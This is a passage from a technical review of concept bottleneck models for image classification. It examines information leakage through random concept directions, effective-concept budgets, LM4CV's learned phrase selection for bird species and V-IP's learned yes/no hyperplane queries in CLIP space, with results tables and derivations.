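for every image. The classifier has undone the dictionary and recovered the linear probe. Nothing in this argument depends on what the rows of P mean, so it applies equally to bird attributes, Roman law and random directions. Yan and colleagues suspected a similar cause. They point out that scores along d perpendicular directions preserve all the information in an embedding of d numbers, and they conjecture that CLIP's embeddings of random words are nearly perpendicular.

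This doesn't explain why 256 random phrases worked almost as well as 512. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a result for shorter lists. Take any linear function of the embedding, with weights w, and approximate it as well as possible from K random scores. The average squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² when K < d, and 0 when K ≥ d

where λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls in a straight line as K grows, so half as many directions as dimensions removes half of it.

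The true error can be much smaller than this bound, because real embeddings don't fill all the dimensions available to them. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out the case in which they lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, where m is smaller than d. Every embedding can then be written as a = Uz, where z has only m numbers and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The scores are c = PUz. If P is random and K is at least m, the matrix PU has rank m with probability one, which means it can be undone:

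z = (PU)⁺ c, and so a = U (PU)⁺ c

This recovers each embedding exactly from as few as m scores. It also works if a reversible function such as tanh is applied to each score first, provided the classifier can undo that function.

Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface rather than a flat one. A theorem on random projections covers this case too, though only approximately. The number of random directions needed to preserve distances grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. Recovering the embedding may then require a non-linear classifier. V-IP's classifier is a neural network, so it could learn to do this from soft answers.

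*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* gives a similar geometric explanation of leakage, in which computing soft scores projects the data onto the directions of the concept weights, a projection that preserves some of the data's structure.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and an image shows a cat if a₁ is larger and a dog if a₂ is larger. The dictionary contains two irrelevant words, "teapot" with direction (0.8, 0.6) and "Tuesday" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The soft scores are

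teapot = 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂

Tuesday = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

| Image | Embedding | "Teapot" score | "Tuesday" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Dog A | (1, 3) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Cat B | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Dog B | (4, 6) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Subtracting one score from the other gives 0.2(a₁ − a₂), so the rule "cat if the teapot score is higher" is correct for every image. The two scores also determine the whole embedding. For Cat A, a₁ = (0.8 × 3.0 − 0.6 × 2.6) / 0.28 = 3 and a₂ = (0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 3.0) / 0.28 = 1.

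If the answers are hard instead, with "yes" for any score above zero, all four images get "yes, yes", and no classifier can use them to separate the cats from the dogs. Raising both thresholds to 2.8 separates Cat A ("yes, no") from Dog A ("no, yes"), but Cat B and Dog B still get the same answers. At any thresholds, two hard answers have only four possible combinations, and the classifier has to give the same output for all images that share a combination.

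This protection weakens as the list grows, so hard answers restrict a classifier strongly only when there are few of them. If the thresholds are at zero, the chance that a random direction gives two embeddings different answers is the angle between them divided by 180°. Two embeddings 30° apart will therefore differ on about a sixth of the answers, or 85 out of 512. With hundreds of random hard answers, a classifier can estimate such angles quite well and use them to work out roughly where each embedding lies.

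### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing CBMs at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC). This is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the classifier) / (number of classes)

To reach a target such as NEC = 5, they start with the strongest penalty on the weights, which leaves the fewest non-zero weights, and relax it step by step until the classifier is close to the target. They then delete the smallest weights to reach the target exactly. At NEC = 5, a person can read every concept that counts for or against a class.

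Without such a limit, a short explanation can be misleading. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each class in bird classifiers, 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's changed, so showing only their top five concepts would leave out much of what determined the result.

The next table gives accuracy at NEC = 5, with random directions as the control. VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues' own system, uses an object detector to find a language model's phrases in the training images, then trains the concept scores on the detections.

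| Data set and image encoder | Random directions | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | – | 73.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |

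With CLIP, the limit clearly separates real concepts from random ones. A method's lead over random directions is more informative than its raw accuracy. Label-free CBM leads by 35 points on ImageNet but by only 6 on birds, which suggests that its bird scores contain little information specific to the phrases.

The last row shows that a limit isn't always enough. Random directions reached 68.9% on birds, 15 points above Label-free CBM. The likely reason is the image encoder, a ResNet-18 that, according to Tapli and colleagues, had already been fine-tuned on the bird data set. Its embeddings therefore separate the photographs by species before the dictionary is applied. The five directions for each class are also chosen from 512, which allows about 288 billion combinations, and some will suit the class by luck. Without the random baseline, a reader might have taken 68.9% with five concepts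 per class as good evidence for a dictionary.

NEC also doesn't measure the size of the whole dictionary. To predict a species, the classifier compares the scores of all 200 classes, and at NEC = 5 these can involve up to 1,000 weights and all 512 directions. Yan and colleagues' classifier uses every entry for every class, so Srivastava and colleagues had to cut its dictionary to five entries in total to reach NEC = 5. The reduced classifier reached 3.6% on birds, far below random directions, but the random baseline's dictionary was about a hundred times as large.

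A low NEC also doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean what their names suggest. A dictionary of 200 species names could be very accurate at NEC = 1. VLG-CBM has a milder form of this problem, because its object detector looks only for the phrases written for an image's own class. VLG-CBM labels all other phrases "absent" without checking, so the score for "red legs" can partly detect the species whose lists include that phrase. The 60.4% shows that VLG-CBM's scores are efficient, but some of that efficiency may come from the class labels.

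### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues try to stop the classifier from undoing the dictionary. They compute the concept scores with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The concept layer and the classifier then no longer multiply into a single matrix.

With this change, replacing the GPT-3 list with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 25 points, from about 85% to around 60%, while the linear model's accuracy hardly changed. Results with random strings also varied more across ten training runs. But 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the ReLU makes the dictionary matter more without forcing the model to depend on the meaning of the phrases.

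It also lowers accuracy. With the real list, the linear model reached 88.0% and the non-linear one 82.3%. Training the classifier both to predict the labels and to imitate a linear probe raised these figures to 90.4% and 85.6%. Tapli and colleagues say that models trained this way still need checking for leakage, which is a reasonable worry because the probe they imitate uses no concepts.

### Scoring the list before training

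Tapli and colleagues call their entropy check "goodness of concepts". For an image with standardised similarity scores c₁, …, c_K for its top K phrases, it computes

p_k = exp(c_k) / Σ_j exp(c_j), H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

and averages H over the images. In a second version, they average the scores within each class first. Lower values are better.

The check works well with SAIL, the vision-language model they used for their main results. On ImageNet-100, the GPT-3 list scored 3.66 (lower is better), Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. With CLIP, which most of the systems described so far rely on, the GPT-3 list and Roman law scored almost the same, at 4.479 and 4.480. On birds, Roman law even scored better with CLIP (4.42) than the human-written attributes did (4.46).

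The researchers tested four vision-language models on three data sets, and the Roman law list scored better in four of the twelve combinations. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the measure consistently separates relevant from irrelevant concepts. The measure can identify a useless list when used with SAIL, but with CLIP its score is weak evidence of whether a list is useful.

### Hard answers

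For random directions, hard yes-or-no answers remove the small differences in score that make reconstruction possible. Training can give concept scores another source of class information by making the "yes" itself depend on the class.

Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect of hard answers in that case. They trained joint CBMs on the birds, then fitted a new linear classifier to the concept scores, once with soft answers and once with hard ones. When the CBM was trained on the majority-vote labels, accuracy was 69.0% with soft answers and 68.5% with hard ones. When it was trained on the workers' labels for each photograph, accuracy was 57.2% with soft answers and 52.1% with hard ones.

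The difference is small because of the voted labels. They give each species its own pattern of 112 yes/no answers, so a model that recognises the species can reproduce the pattern, and the classifier can look up the species from it. Hard answers usefully limit the information in each answer, but they can't prevent this. Checking whether a "yes" is true requires a separate test.

### The case for keeping leakage

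Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues against removing leakage, wants models to use the information that a list lacks in a controlled way, which he calls benign leakage. His definition splits each concept's representation into a part that changes when a person corrects the concept and a remainder R. The remainder should supply all the class information in the image X that the true concepts C lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

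Information about the concept itself should sit in the part that the correction changes.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the classification error after every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. Several kinds of leaky model had stopped responding to corrections when they had only 22 bird concepts, but they responded again with the extra term. His model with 500 unnamed units also predicted the named concepts almost as well as the independent CBM did.

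He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as when he trained the independent CBM twice (4.5). Without the extra term, only 2.0 were the same. He concludes that if the independent CBM counts as interpretable, the leaky model should too.

The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier's five largest weights may account for only part of its decisions, as the experiment with deleted weights showed. Here, 500 unnamed units can together have a large effect, and they must, since the leaky model was 26 points more accurate than the independent CBM.

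His evidence from corrections has the same weakness as Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, because the voted "true" values contain information about the species. A model can also respond well to corrections even if its scores poorly reflect what it is doing.

One of the leaky designs he cites as responding well is the concept embedding model, which keeps a vector for each concept besides the visible score. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predicted species still changed in 19% of cases, with almost nothing in the scores to explain why.

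His remedy also requires true concept labels during training. Label-free CBM and similar systems don't have them, although he says his argument applies most strongly to concept lists taken from the kind of large pretrained models these systems use. The remedy isn't defined for random strings, because no image has a true value for "psybxtfoqxqlw".

His argument still holds for someone who wants an accurate classifier that can be corrected and is willing to accept partial explanations. It doesn't help with comparing dictionaries, because a model with 500 free units could make up for a poor list almost as easily as for a good one. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is harmless, but they want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

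### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of dictionaries needs a small budget, hard answers or a random baseline of equal size. The random baseline is the most reliable, because the ResNet-18 result shows that a small number of concepts per class can be too weak a limit, and long lists of hard answers can still reveal the embedding. The random baseline has to use the same image encoder, classifier and budget as the real dictionary, and the reported result should be the difference between the two.

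When a system is trained on concept labels, the control has to cover that training too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. Shuffling preserves how often each label occurs and how often labels occur together, but removes their connection to the images and classes. Any accuracy that remains must come from leakage. The test on Label-free CBM required disabling a cut-off that would otherwise have removed every shuffled concept, so that system has some built-in protection against labels that don't fit the images at all.

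In Chan and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3's bird phrases with the CUB attributes, the GPT-3 list had no clear lead after 16 soft answers but did after 96. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, random words did poorly with 64 soft scores but came close to their best with 256. Some of the GPT-3 list's lead at 96 may therefore come from phrases that point in more varied directions, whether or not they describe birds better.

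## Choosing 32 attributes for 200 bird species

Yan and colleagues found that random words work as well as GPT-3's phrases in a long list, then looked for a way to choose a short list. Their method learns a small set of vectors in CLIP's embedding space and then replaces each vector with a written phrase. With only 32 phrases for all 200 species in CUB, it correctly identified 60.27% of the test birds.

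### The method

Yan and colleagues start with the same kind of pool as in their random-word experiment: GPT-3's visual features for each class, embedded by CLIP.

Nobody could try every subset of such a pool. Even 440 phrases, the size of one pool they built for birds, allow more than 10⁴⁸ choices of 32. They therefore search among vectors instead of phrases. They create K free vectors e₁, …, e_K with as many dimensions as CLIP's embeddings. The dot products of these vectors with an image embedding v give K scores, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the scores. Training adjusts the vectors and the classifier together to minimise

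classification loss + λ × (average of D(e_j) over the K vectors)

D is the Mahalanobis distance between a vector and the pool's text embeddings, which have mean μ and covariance matrix S:

D(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ))

This measures distance in standard deviations. If the text embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in another, moving 0.05 from the mean carries a penalty of 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Without such a penalty, the vectors could drift far from any phrase.

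A greedy search then takes the vectors in order and matches each one to the unused phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. Yan and colleagues discard the vectors and retrain the linear classifier on CLIP's scores for the chosen phrases. Every entry in the final dictionary is therefore a GPT-3 phrase, and training only determines which phrases are included.

The classification loss can't determine the individual vectors. If E is the matrix with the vectors as rows and W is the classifier, the class scores are WEv. For any invertible K × K matrix A,

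(W A⁻¹)(A E) v = W E v

so the vectors in AE, with a matching classifier, make exactly the same predictions as those in E. What the loss can determine is the K-dimensional space that the vectors span. Many sets of vectors span the same space, and their nearest phrases can be quite different. The penalty favours sets that lie among the text embeddings, but it is lowest at the mean μ, so it doesn't pull a vector towards any particular phrase.

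The penalty helps with longer lists, raising bird accuracy from 55.88% to 60.27% with 32 phrases and from 60.73% to 64.25% with 64. With 8 or 16 phrases, accuracy was slightly higher without it. Yan and colleagues tried several values of λ, including zero, and their main results for those two sizes use λ = 0.

### Other ways of choosing phrases

Yan and colleagues compared their search with four simpler methods. Uniform sampling draws phrases at random from the pool. K-means sorts the phrase embeddings into K clusters and takes the phrase nearest the centre of each. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the embeddings' K main directions and takes the phrases closest to them. The similarity method takes the phrases with the highest average CLIP score across all images.

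| Selection method | Birds, 8 phrases | Birds, 16 | Birds, 32 | CIFAR-100, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned search | 31.67% | 48.55% | 60.27% | 66.30% |
| Uniform sampling | 7.02% | 25.98% | 40.58% | 64.34% |
| SVD | 6.52% | 20.02% | 35.83% | 64.99% |
| K-means | 16.83% | 21.02% | 32.76% | 64.41% |
| Similarity | 4.73% | 9.72% | 18.00% | 62.79% |

With 32 bird phrases, k-means and SVD did worse than random selection. Both select phrases that represent the variety in the pool, and much of that variety may be useless for telling species apart. On CIFAR-100, the learned search was only 1.3 points ahead of SVD. That data set includes kangaroos, castles and telephones, so almost any varied set of phrases probably separates many of its classes.

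None of the four simpler methods uses the class labels, so the table is good evidence that labels help in choosing bird phrases, but it doesn't show whether the free vectors are necessary. LaBo is a better comparison because it uses the labels to pick phrases directly. Yan and colleagues report 60.93% accuracy for LaBo and 63.88% for their own search with 200 bird phrases, and 62.61% and 64.05% with 400. With 100 phrases on CIFAR-100, the two are almost identical (75.10% and 75.12%). The learned search's larger advantage is that it can use fewer phrases than there are classes, while LaBo needs at least one per class. With 32 bird phrases, the search was nearly as accurate as LaBo with 200.

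### Comparison with the human-written attributes

Yan and colleagues also compared their phrases with CUB's own attributes, using a linear classifier each time.

| Questions | Answers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB attributes | Workers' yes/no labels | 4.02% | 7.31% | 10.11% | 47.38% |
| CUB attributes | CLIP scores | 12.64% | 26.41% | 28.69% | 52.60% |
| Learned selection of GPT-3 phrases | CLIP scores | 31.67% | 48.55% | 60.27% | 65.17% |

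The last column shows the effects of the questions and the answers separately. Keeping all 312 questions but replacing the workers' answers with CLIP's scores adds 5.2 points. Replacing the questions as well adds another 12.6. CLIP's soft scores can carry more information than a yes or no, so the first gain doesn't mean that CLIP judges the attributes more accurately than people do. Using the workers' certainty ratings to soften their labels lowered accuracy to 43.37%.

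A likely reason for the 12.6-point lead of GPT-3's phrases over the CUB attributes is that many of the attributes differ only in a colour or a shape, which makes their scores redundant, like those of the coloured-wing phrases. It is less likely that GPT-3's phrases lead because they describe birds better, since 512 phrases made of random words reached 64.79% in Yan and colleagues' tests, also about 12 points above the CUB attributes.

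Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They used ChatGPT to list colours and the possible shapes of each body part, and combined these into the pool of 440 phrases, such as "red round wings". The learned search reached only 47.46% with 32 phrases from this pool, although all of them describe birds.

The gap is much larger at 32 attributes, 60.27% against 28.69%, but the comparison isn't fair. Yan and colleagues chose the smaller human subsets by taking the attributes with the highest total confidence scores over all the photographs. These totals don't measure whether an attribute distinguishes one species from another, while the learned search is trained to find phrases that do. The closest equivalent for the GPT-3 phrases is the similarity method, which reached 18.00% with 32 phrases, well below the 28.69% for the CUB attributes. A fair test would also run the learned search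 on the 312 CUB attributes.

### Changing the pool and the image model

In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the bird pool with phrases that GPT-3 had written for the ImageNet classes. With 32 phrases, bird accuracy was 60.41%, compared with 60.27% for the original pool. With 8, it was 30.81%, compared with 31.67%. The prompts to GPT-3 therefore didn't need to name the 200 species the classifier had to tell apart. The labelled training photographs supplied that information to the search, so researchers could reuse one general pool for many tasks.

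The choice of pool still matters. Yan and colleagues chose CUB for the test partly because ImageNet's classes generally cover its birds, so the new pool must have contained many bird phrases. The prompt also made a large difference in very short lists. With 8 phrases, accuracy fell from 31.67% to 19.64% when they asked GPT-3 for "useless" features of each species, and to 5.85% when they asked for random features of birds in general.

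A more varied pool also gives the search more chances to pick a phrase that doesn't describe the birds it separates. For example, the search could select a phrase about a reptile's scales because its CLIP score happens to be higher for one sparrow than for another.

Accuracy depended even more on the image model than on whether the phrases came from the learned search or a random draw. With 32 phrases, it ranged from about 56% with CLIP's ResNet-50 to 82.60% with the largest model tested, an open version of CLIP. A large CLIP model reached 74.99%. The search ran separately for each model, so some of the improvement may come from different phrases as well as better scores.

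Yan and colleagues also tried replacing the scores with hard yes-or-no answers. For each image, they marked the 32 highest-scoring phrases in the whole pool "yes" and all the others "no", which gave 48.96% accuracy. Keeping the actual scores of those 32 phrases raised accuracy only to 49.43%. Hard answers can thus preserve most of the useful information about an image's top phrases, but the classifier then needs the full pool instead of a short list.

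### The chosen phrases

Many of the 32 bird phrases describe features anyone could look for, such as "yellow head" and "olive green back and wings". Six of the 32 mention a white throat. The greedy search can't use a phrase twice, but it chose near-duplicates such as "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". Other phrases mix appearance with behaviour, such as "Large feet for scratching in leaf litter".

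Two phrases name a kind of bird. One is "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species", and the other describes the colours of male mallards. Such a name can affect the score more than the rest of the phrase does. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to classify images with prompts that combined a class name and a description. Shuffling the descriptions among the classes barely changed accuracy on nine data sets, but removing the names lowered it sharply. A high score for the mallard phrase may therefore mean that the bird looks like a mallard, even if its head is not the colour described.

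A short list is easier to correct by hand. In Yan and colleagues' examples, changing a single CLIP score by 0.03 was enough to fix a wrong prediction. But this also means that a small error in one score can change the predicted species.

They tested the phrases on people with CIFAR-10, because hundreds of classes are hard to compare. Mechanical Turk workers saw sample images and two sets of four phrases, one learned and one drawn at random from the same pool, and judged which set would be more useful for telling the ten classes apart. Five workers compared the learned set with each of 100 random sets. The workers preferred the learned set in 31.6% of judgments and the random set in 19.0%, and called the remaining 49.4% a tie. This preference is modest, and the test covered only one learned set. The difference in accuracy between learned and random bird phrases was far larger, so phrases that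 help a classifier a lot may look only slightly better to people.

### Later comparisons

Later researchers have used the method as a baseline, under the name LM4CV. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 98.34% of LM4CV's predictions changed, compared with 81% of LaBo's.

They also found that its explanations often didn't match the photograph. With a dictionary of only five phrases, the phrase about pelicans appeared in the explanations for three different birds. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the small number of phrases. The scale of the scores probably contributes too. An explanation ranks phrases by weight times score, and Yan and colleagues note that CLIP's raw scores are all positive. A phrase with a large positive weight therefore adds a large amount even when the photograph doesn't show the feature. In one explanation,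 a phrase about a reddish-brown head contributed +382.61 and one about mottled brown feathers −243.90. Subtracting each phrase's average score first, as Chan and colleagues do for V-IP, would make these numbers easier to interpret.

Srivastava and colleagues report that LM4CV with CLIP's ResNet-50 averages 15.25% accuracy on birds over dictionaries of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 phrases. This is hard to reconcile with the original results. Yan and colleagues reached 24.28% with 8 phrases and 38.95% with 16, using the same encoder. If accuracy doesn't fall as phrases are added, the average over the six dictionary sizes should be at least 27%. The later version of the method must differ substantially from the original, so its 3.6% accuracy with five phrases may also be too low.

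Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different team, tested LM4CV with a large CLIP model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*. It reached 73.4% accuracy on birds, compared with 84.4% for a linear probe. They also checked whether each concept score depended on the right part of the bird. They located the point in the image that contributed most to the score and counted a hit if a 90 × 90 pixel window around it contained the labelled body part. The window covers 16% of the image, so a random guess would sometimes succeed. LM4CV's hit rate was 32.0%, similar to Label-free CBM's 34.3%, while a sequential CBM trained on CUB's concept labels reached 56.2%. The test counts any concept missing from a system's dictionary as a miss, which could disadvantage a method that selects a short list.

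## Learned hyperplanes in CLIP's embedding space

Yan and colleagues discard their learned vectors once they have found written phrases close to them. In the first version of their paper on learned queries, from December 2023, Kolek and colleagues keep theirs and use them as questions in V-IP. With the learned dictionary, V-IP needed only four yes/no answers to reach 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the questions have no wording, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one means.

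### From phrases to hyperplanes

A CLIP query with a hard answer compares a dot product with a threshold. If E(x) is the image's embedding, w the query's vector and b the threshold, the answer is

q(x) = sgn(⟨w, E(x)⟩ − b)

where sgn gives +1 for yes and −1 for no. The points at which the dot product equals b form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, b fixes its position along w, and the answer tells which side the image is on.

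In a written query, w is the embedding of a phrase. Kolek and colleagues allow any vector w and any threshold b, so written queries are a special case. The best possible learned dictionary therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best written one of the same size. But training may not find that dictionary, and a dictionary that fits the training images well may not fit new ones as well.

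Yes-or-no answers also constrain the individual vectors. In Yan and colleagues' method, mixing the vectors leaves every prediction unchanged if the linear classifier is adjusted to match. With yes-or-no answers, tilting a hyperplane changes which images get a yes, and adjusting the classifier can't reverse that.

V-IP trains a classifier with weights θ and a querier with weights ψ for a given dictionary Q, by minimising the expected KL divergence J_Q(θ, ψ). Kolek and colleagues minimise over the dictionary as well:

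min over Q of [ min over θ, ψ of J_Q(θ, ψ) ]

The dictionary is meant to be interpretable, sufficient and able to give short explanations. The loss covers only the last two, because it falls when a few answers are enough to predict the class. It has no term for whether a person could say what a query means. The method relies on the yes/no format and on CLIP's tendency to place images with similar content close together to make the queries interpretable.

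### Training the dictionary

Each query has a trainable vector v and two trainable numbers, γ and β. Batch normalisation, a standard technique for stabilising training, rescales the dot products using their mean μ and standard deviation σ over the images:

t(x) = γ (⟨v/‖v‖, E(x)⟩ − μ) / σ + β, q(x) = sgn t(x)

Suppose the dot products for one vector have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02. With γ = 1 and β = 0, an image with a dot product of 0.23 gets t = 1.5, so the answer is yes. If training lowers β to −2, the same image gets t = −0.5 and the answer becomes no, because the threshold has moved from 0.20 to 0.24.

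The vectors start as random draws, with γ = 1 and β = 0. Each hyperplane therefore starts at the average dot product and divides the training images roughly in half. This is useful because an uneven split limits the information in a yes/no answer. Kolek and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly lower without the normalisation.

Gradient descent has difficulty with the sign function because its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so a small change to a hyperplane usually has no effect on the loss. The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator. The classifier still receives the sign function's output, +1 or −1, but the gradient calculation replaces sgn(t) with the smooth function tanh(t). The slope of tanh is 1 at t = 0 and about 0.01 at t = 3, so the images closest to a hyperplane affect its updates most.

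Training has three phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, the dictionary and the classifier train together on randomly chosen sets of questions, without a querier.
2. In the querier phase, the dictionary stays fixed while the querier and the classifier train as in ordinary V-IP.
3. In the dictionary phase, the querier stays fixed while the dictionary and the classifier train on histories that the querier builds.

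The second and third phases can alternate, but a single pass was enough when each phase ran until it converged. Separating the phases matters because the querier learns to choose from a particular set of questions and needs more training when they change. Training everything at once gave 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after four questions, compared with 95% for the phased method. Leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy after three questions from 73% to 66%. Both gaps were larger on CIFAR-100.

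The alternation resembles K-SVD, a classical algorithm that learns a dictionary of basic signals for rebuilding images. K-SVD alternates between choosing a few entries for each signal and improving the entries. Learned dictionaries generally perform better than hand-crafted ones in that field, and Kolek and colleagues expected the same for queries. The analogy only concerns performance, since K-SVD's entries don't need to mean anything to a person.

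### Results on three data sets

The experiments used a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and small two-layer networks for the querier and classifier. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Learned queries | 50 | 892 | 1,000 |
| Query budget | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Training epochs (warm-up, querier, dictionary) | 50, 60, 100 | 300, 100, 200 | 400, 100, 200 |

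For comparison, Kolek and colleagues ran V-IP on the GPT-3 phrases from Label-free CBM, once with CLIP's soft scores and once with hard answers. The learned dictionary did better than both on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95% accuracy after four questions, matching a black-box network trained on the full embeddings, while the GPT-3 phrases with soft scores reached 80%.

Starting the vectors at the GPT-3 phrases' embeddings sped up training a little, but random starts were marginally more accurate, so the phrases weren't needed as a starting point either. Larger dictionaries helped up to a point. The smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, did far worse, so the method depends heavily on the embeddings.

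It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better questions. For the hard GPT-3 baseline, Kolek and colleagues set each phrase's threshold at its average score over the training images. If the scores are spread evenly around the average, each phrase gets a yes for about half of all images, even a phrase like "antlers" that fits at most one class in ten. The learned queries had thresholds trained on the class labels. A useful control would keep the GPT-3 phrases and train only their thresholds.

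The soft baseline had a smaller disadvantage. Its scores shared one mean and one standard deviation across the whole list, while each learned query had its own. The baseline's networks could partly correct for this.

Written phrases can come much closer when the answers are better. With yes/no answers from the trained Concept-QA model, V-IP reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10 after an average of 5.5 questions from GPT-3's list. The results aren't directly comparable, because Concept-QA's training also used class labels and this version of V-IP could stop early on easy images. Still, the higher accuracy suggests that poor answers caused much of the 15-point gap on CIFAR-10.

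### How close the dictionary is to the shortest possible code

The 95% can be compared with an upper limit on accuracy that Kolek and colleagues don't calculate. There are at most 2ᵏ patterns of k yes/no answers, even when the questions are chosen adaptively, because each choice depends only on the earlier answers. The classifier predicts one class per pattern, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 2ᵏ/10, or 100% once 2ᵏ passes ten.

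| Questions asked | Highest possible accuracy with hard answers | Learned dictionary, hard answers | GPT-3 phrases, soft answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | – | – |
| 3 | 80% | 73% | – |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 80% |

The learned dictionary therefore uses close to the fewest yes/no answers that can identify each of the ten classes. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, similarly implies that the four answers must carry at least 2.88 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class if predictions are to be right 95% of the time.

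For larger data sets, the minimum is seven questions for 100 classes and eight for 200. The budgets of 15 and 30 questions were two to four times these minimums, so they left much more room for questions that don't split the classes efficiently.

Soft answers aren't bound by this limit, and the GPT-3 baseline exceeded it after one question, reaching 25%. It still did worse than the learned dictionary after four questions.

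### Why the answers are hard

Kolek and colleagues give a geometric argument against soft answers. A soft answer gives the image's distance from one concept's hyperplane, and that distance can also reveal where the image lies relative to another concept's hyperplane.

For example, take two query vectors of length one at an angle of 30°, both with a threshold of zero, and an image embedding of length one. If the first dot product is s, the second must be at least

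s cos 30° − √(1 − s²) sin 30°

For s = 0.6 this is 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12, so the answer to the second question must be yes. If the first answer had been a plain yes, the second could have been either.

They tested this by training a dictionary with soft answers on CIFAR-10. It reached over 50% accuracy after a single question. A classifier has to predict at least six of ten equally common classes to be right more than half the time, so this one was using a single number to sort the images into at least six groups. Kolek and colleagues think it implausible that a single concept could do this, and conclude that the query mixes several concepts or has no meaning. A graded property such as size could in principle separate six classes, but nothing in the training favours a property that people would recognise.

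The claim that a hard answer can't reveal the presence of several concepts is too strong. A yes to "does it have hooves?" also makes it very likely that the animal has four legs. A hard answer limits the information to one bit, but a hyperplane can still use that bit to separate an arbitrary group of classes from the rest.

### Whether the hyperplanes are concepts

The main evidence that the learned queries mean something is a pair of worked examples from CIFAR-10. The first is a photograph of a deer:

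| Question | Classes on the "yes" side | Name given afterwards | Answer | Classes still likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airplane, car, ship, truck | Vehicle or animal | No | Bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse |
| 2 | Cat, dog, frog | Smaller four-legged animal | No | Bird, deer, horse |
| 3 | Deer, horse | Hoofed animal | Yes | Deer, horse |
| 4 | Horse | Horse | No | Deer |

Kolek and colleagues, not the system, came up with the names that make this read like a sensible game of Twenty Questions. For each hyperplane, they calculated what share of each class's training images fell on the positive side, looked at which classes fell on that side, and thought of a description.

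The CIFAR-10 data can't confirm such a description, because "smaller four-legged animal" and "cat, dog or frog" apply to the same CIFAR-10 classes. They differ for rabbits and hamsters, which are in CIFAR-100 but not CIFAR-10. Running the hyperplane on those pictures would be an easy test, but the paper doesn't report one.

The second example, a dog, is harder to interpret. The first two questions are the same as in the first example, and answering yes to the second leaves cat, dog and frog. The third has most of the domesticated animals on its positive side, which removes the frog. The fourth has deer, horses and dogs on its positive side. Kolek and colleagues only list these classes, and no everyday concept obviously covers all three but excludes cats. The query is still useful because it separates dog from cat, the only two classes left, and its answers for deer and horses no longer matter.

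Little in training discourages such groups. Ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and the loss depends on how well a split helps to identify the class. In a space with at least nine dimensions, a hyperplane can separate ten points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. These CLIP embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a hyperplane can almost certainly produce any of the 511 splits of the ten classes' average embeddings.

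But individual photographs scatter around those averages, and groups of similar things are probably easier to separate cleanly. The first question in the examples fits this idea, since it splits the classes four against six even though a clean split of five against five would have been slightly more informative. CLIP's embeddings may therefore make meaningful splits somewhat more likely, particularly for the early questions.

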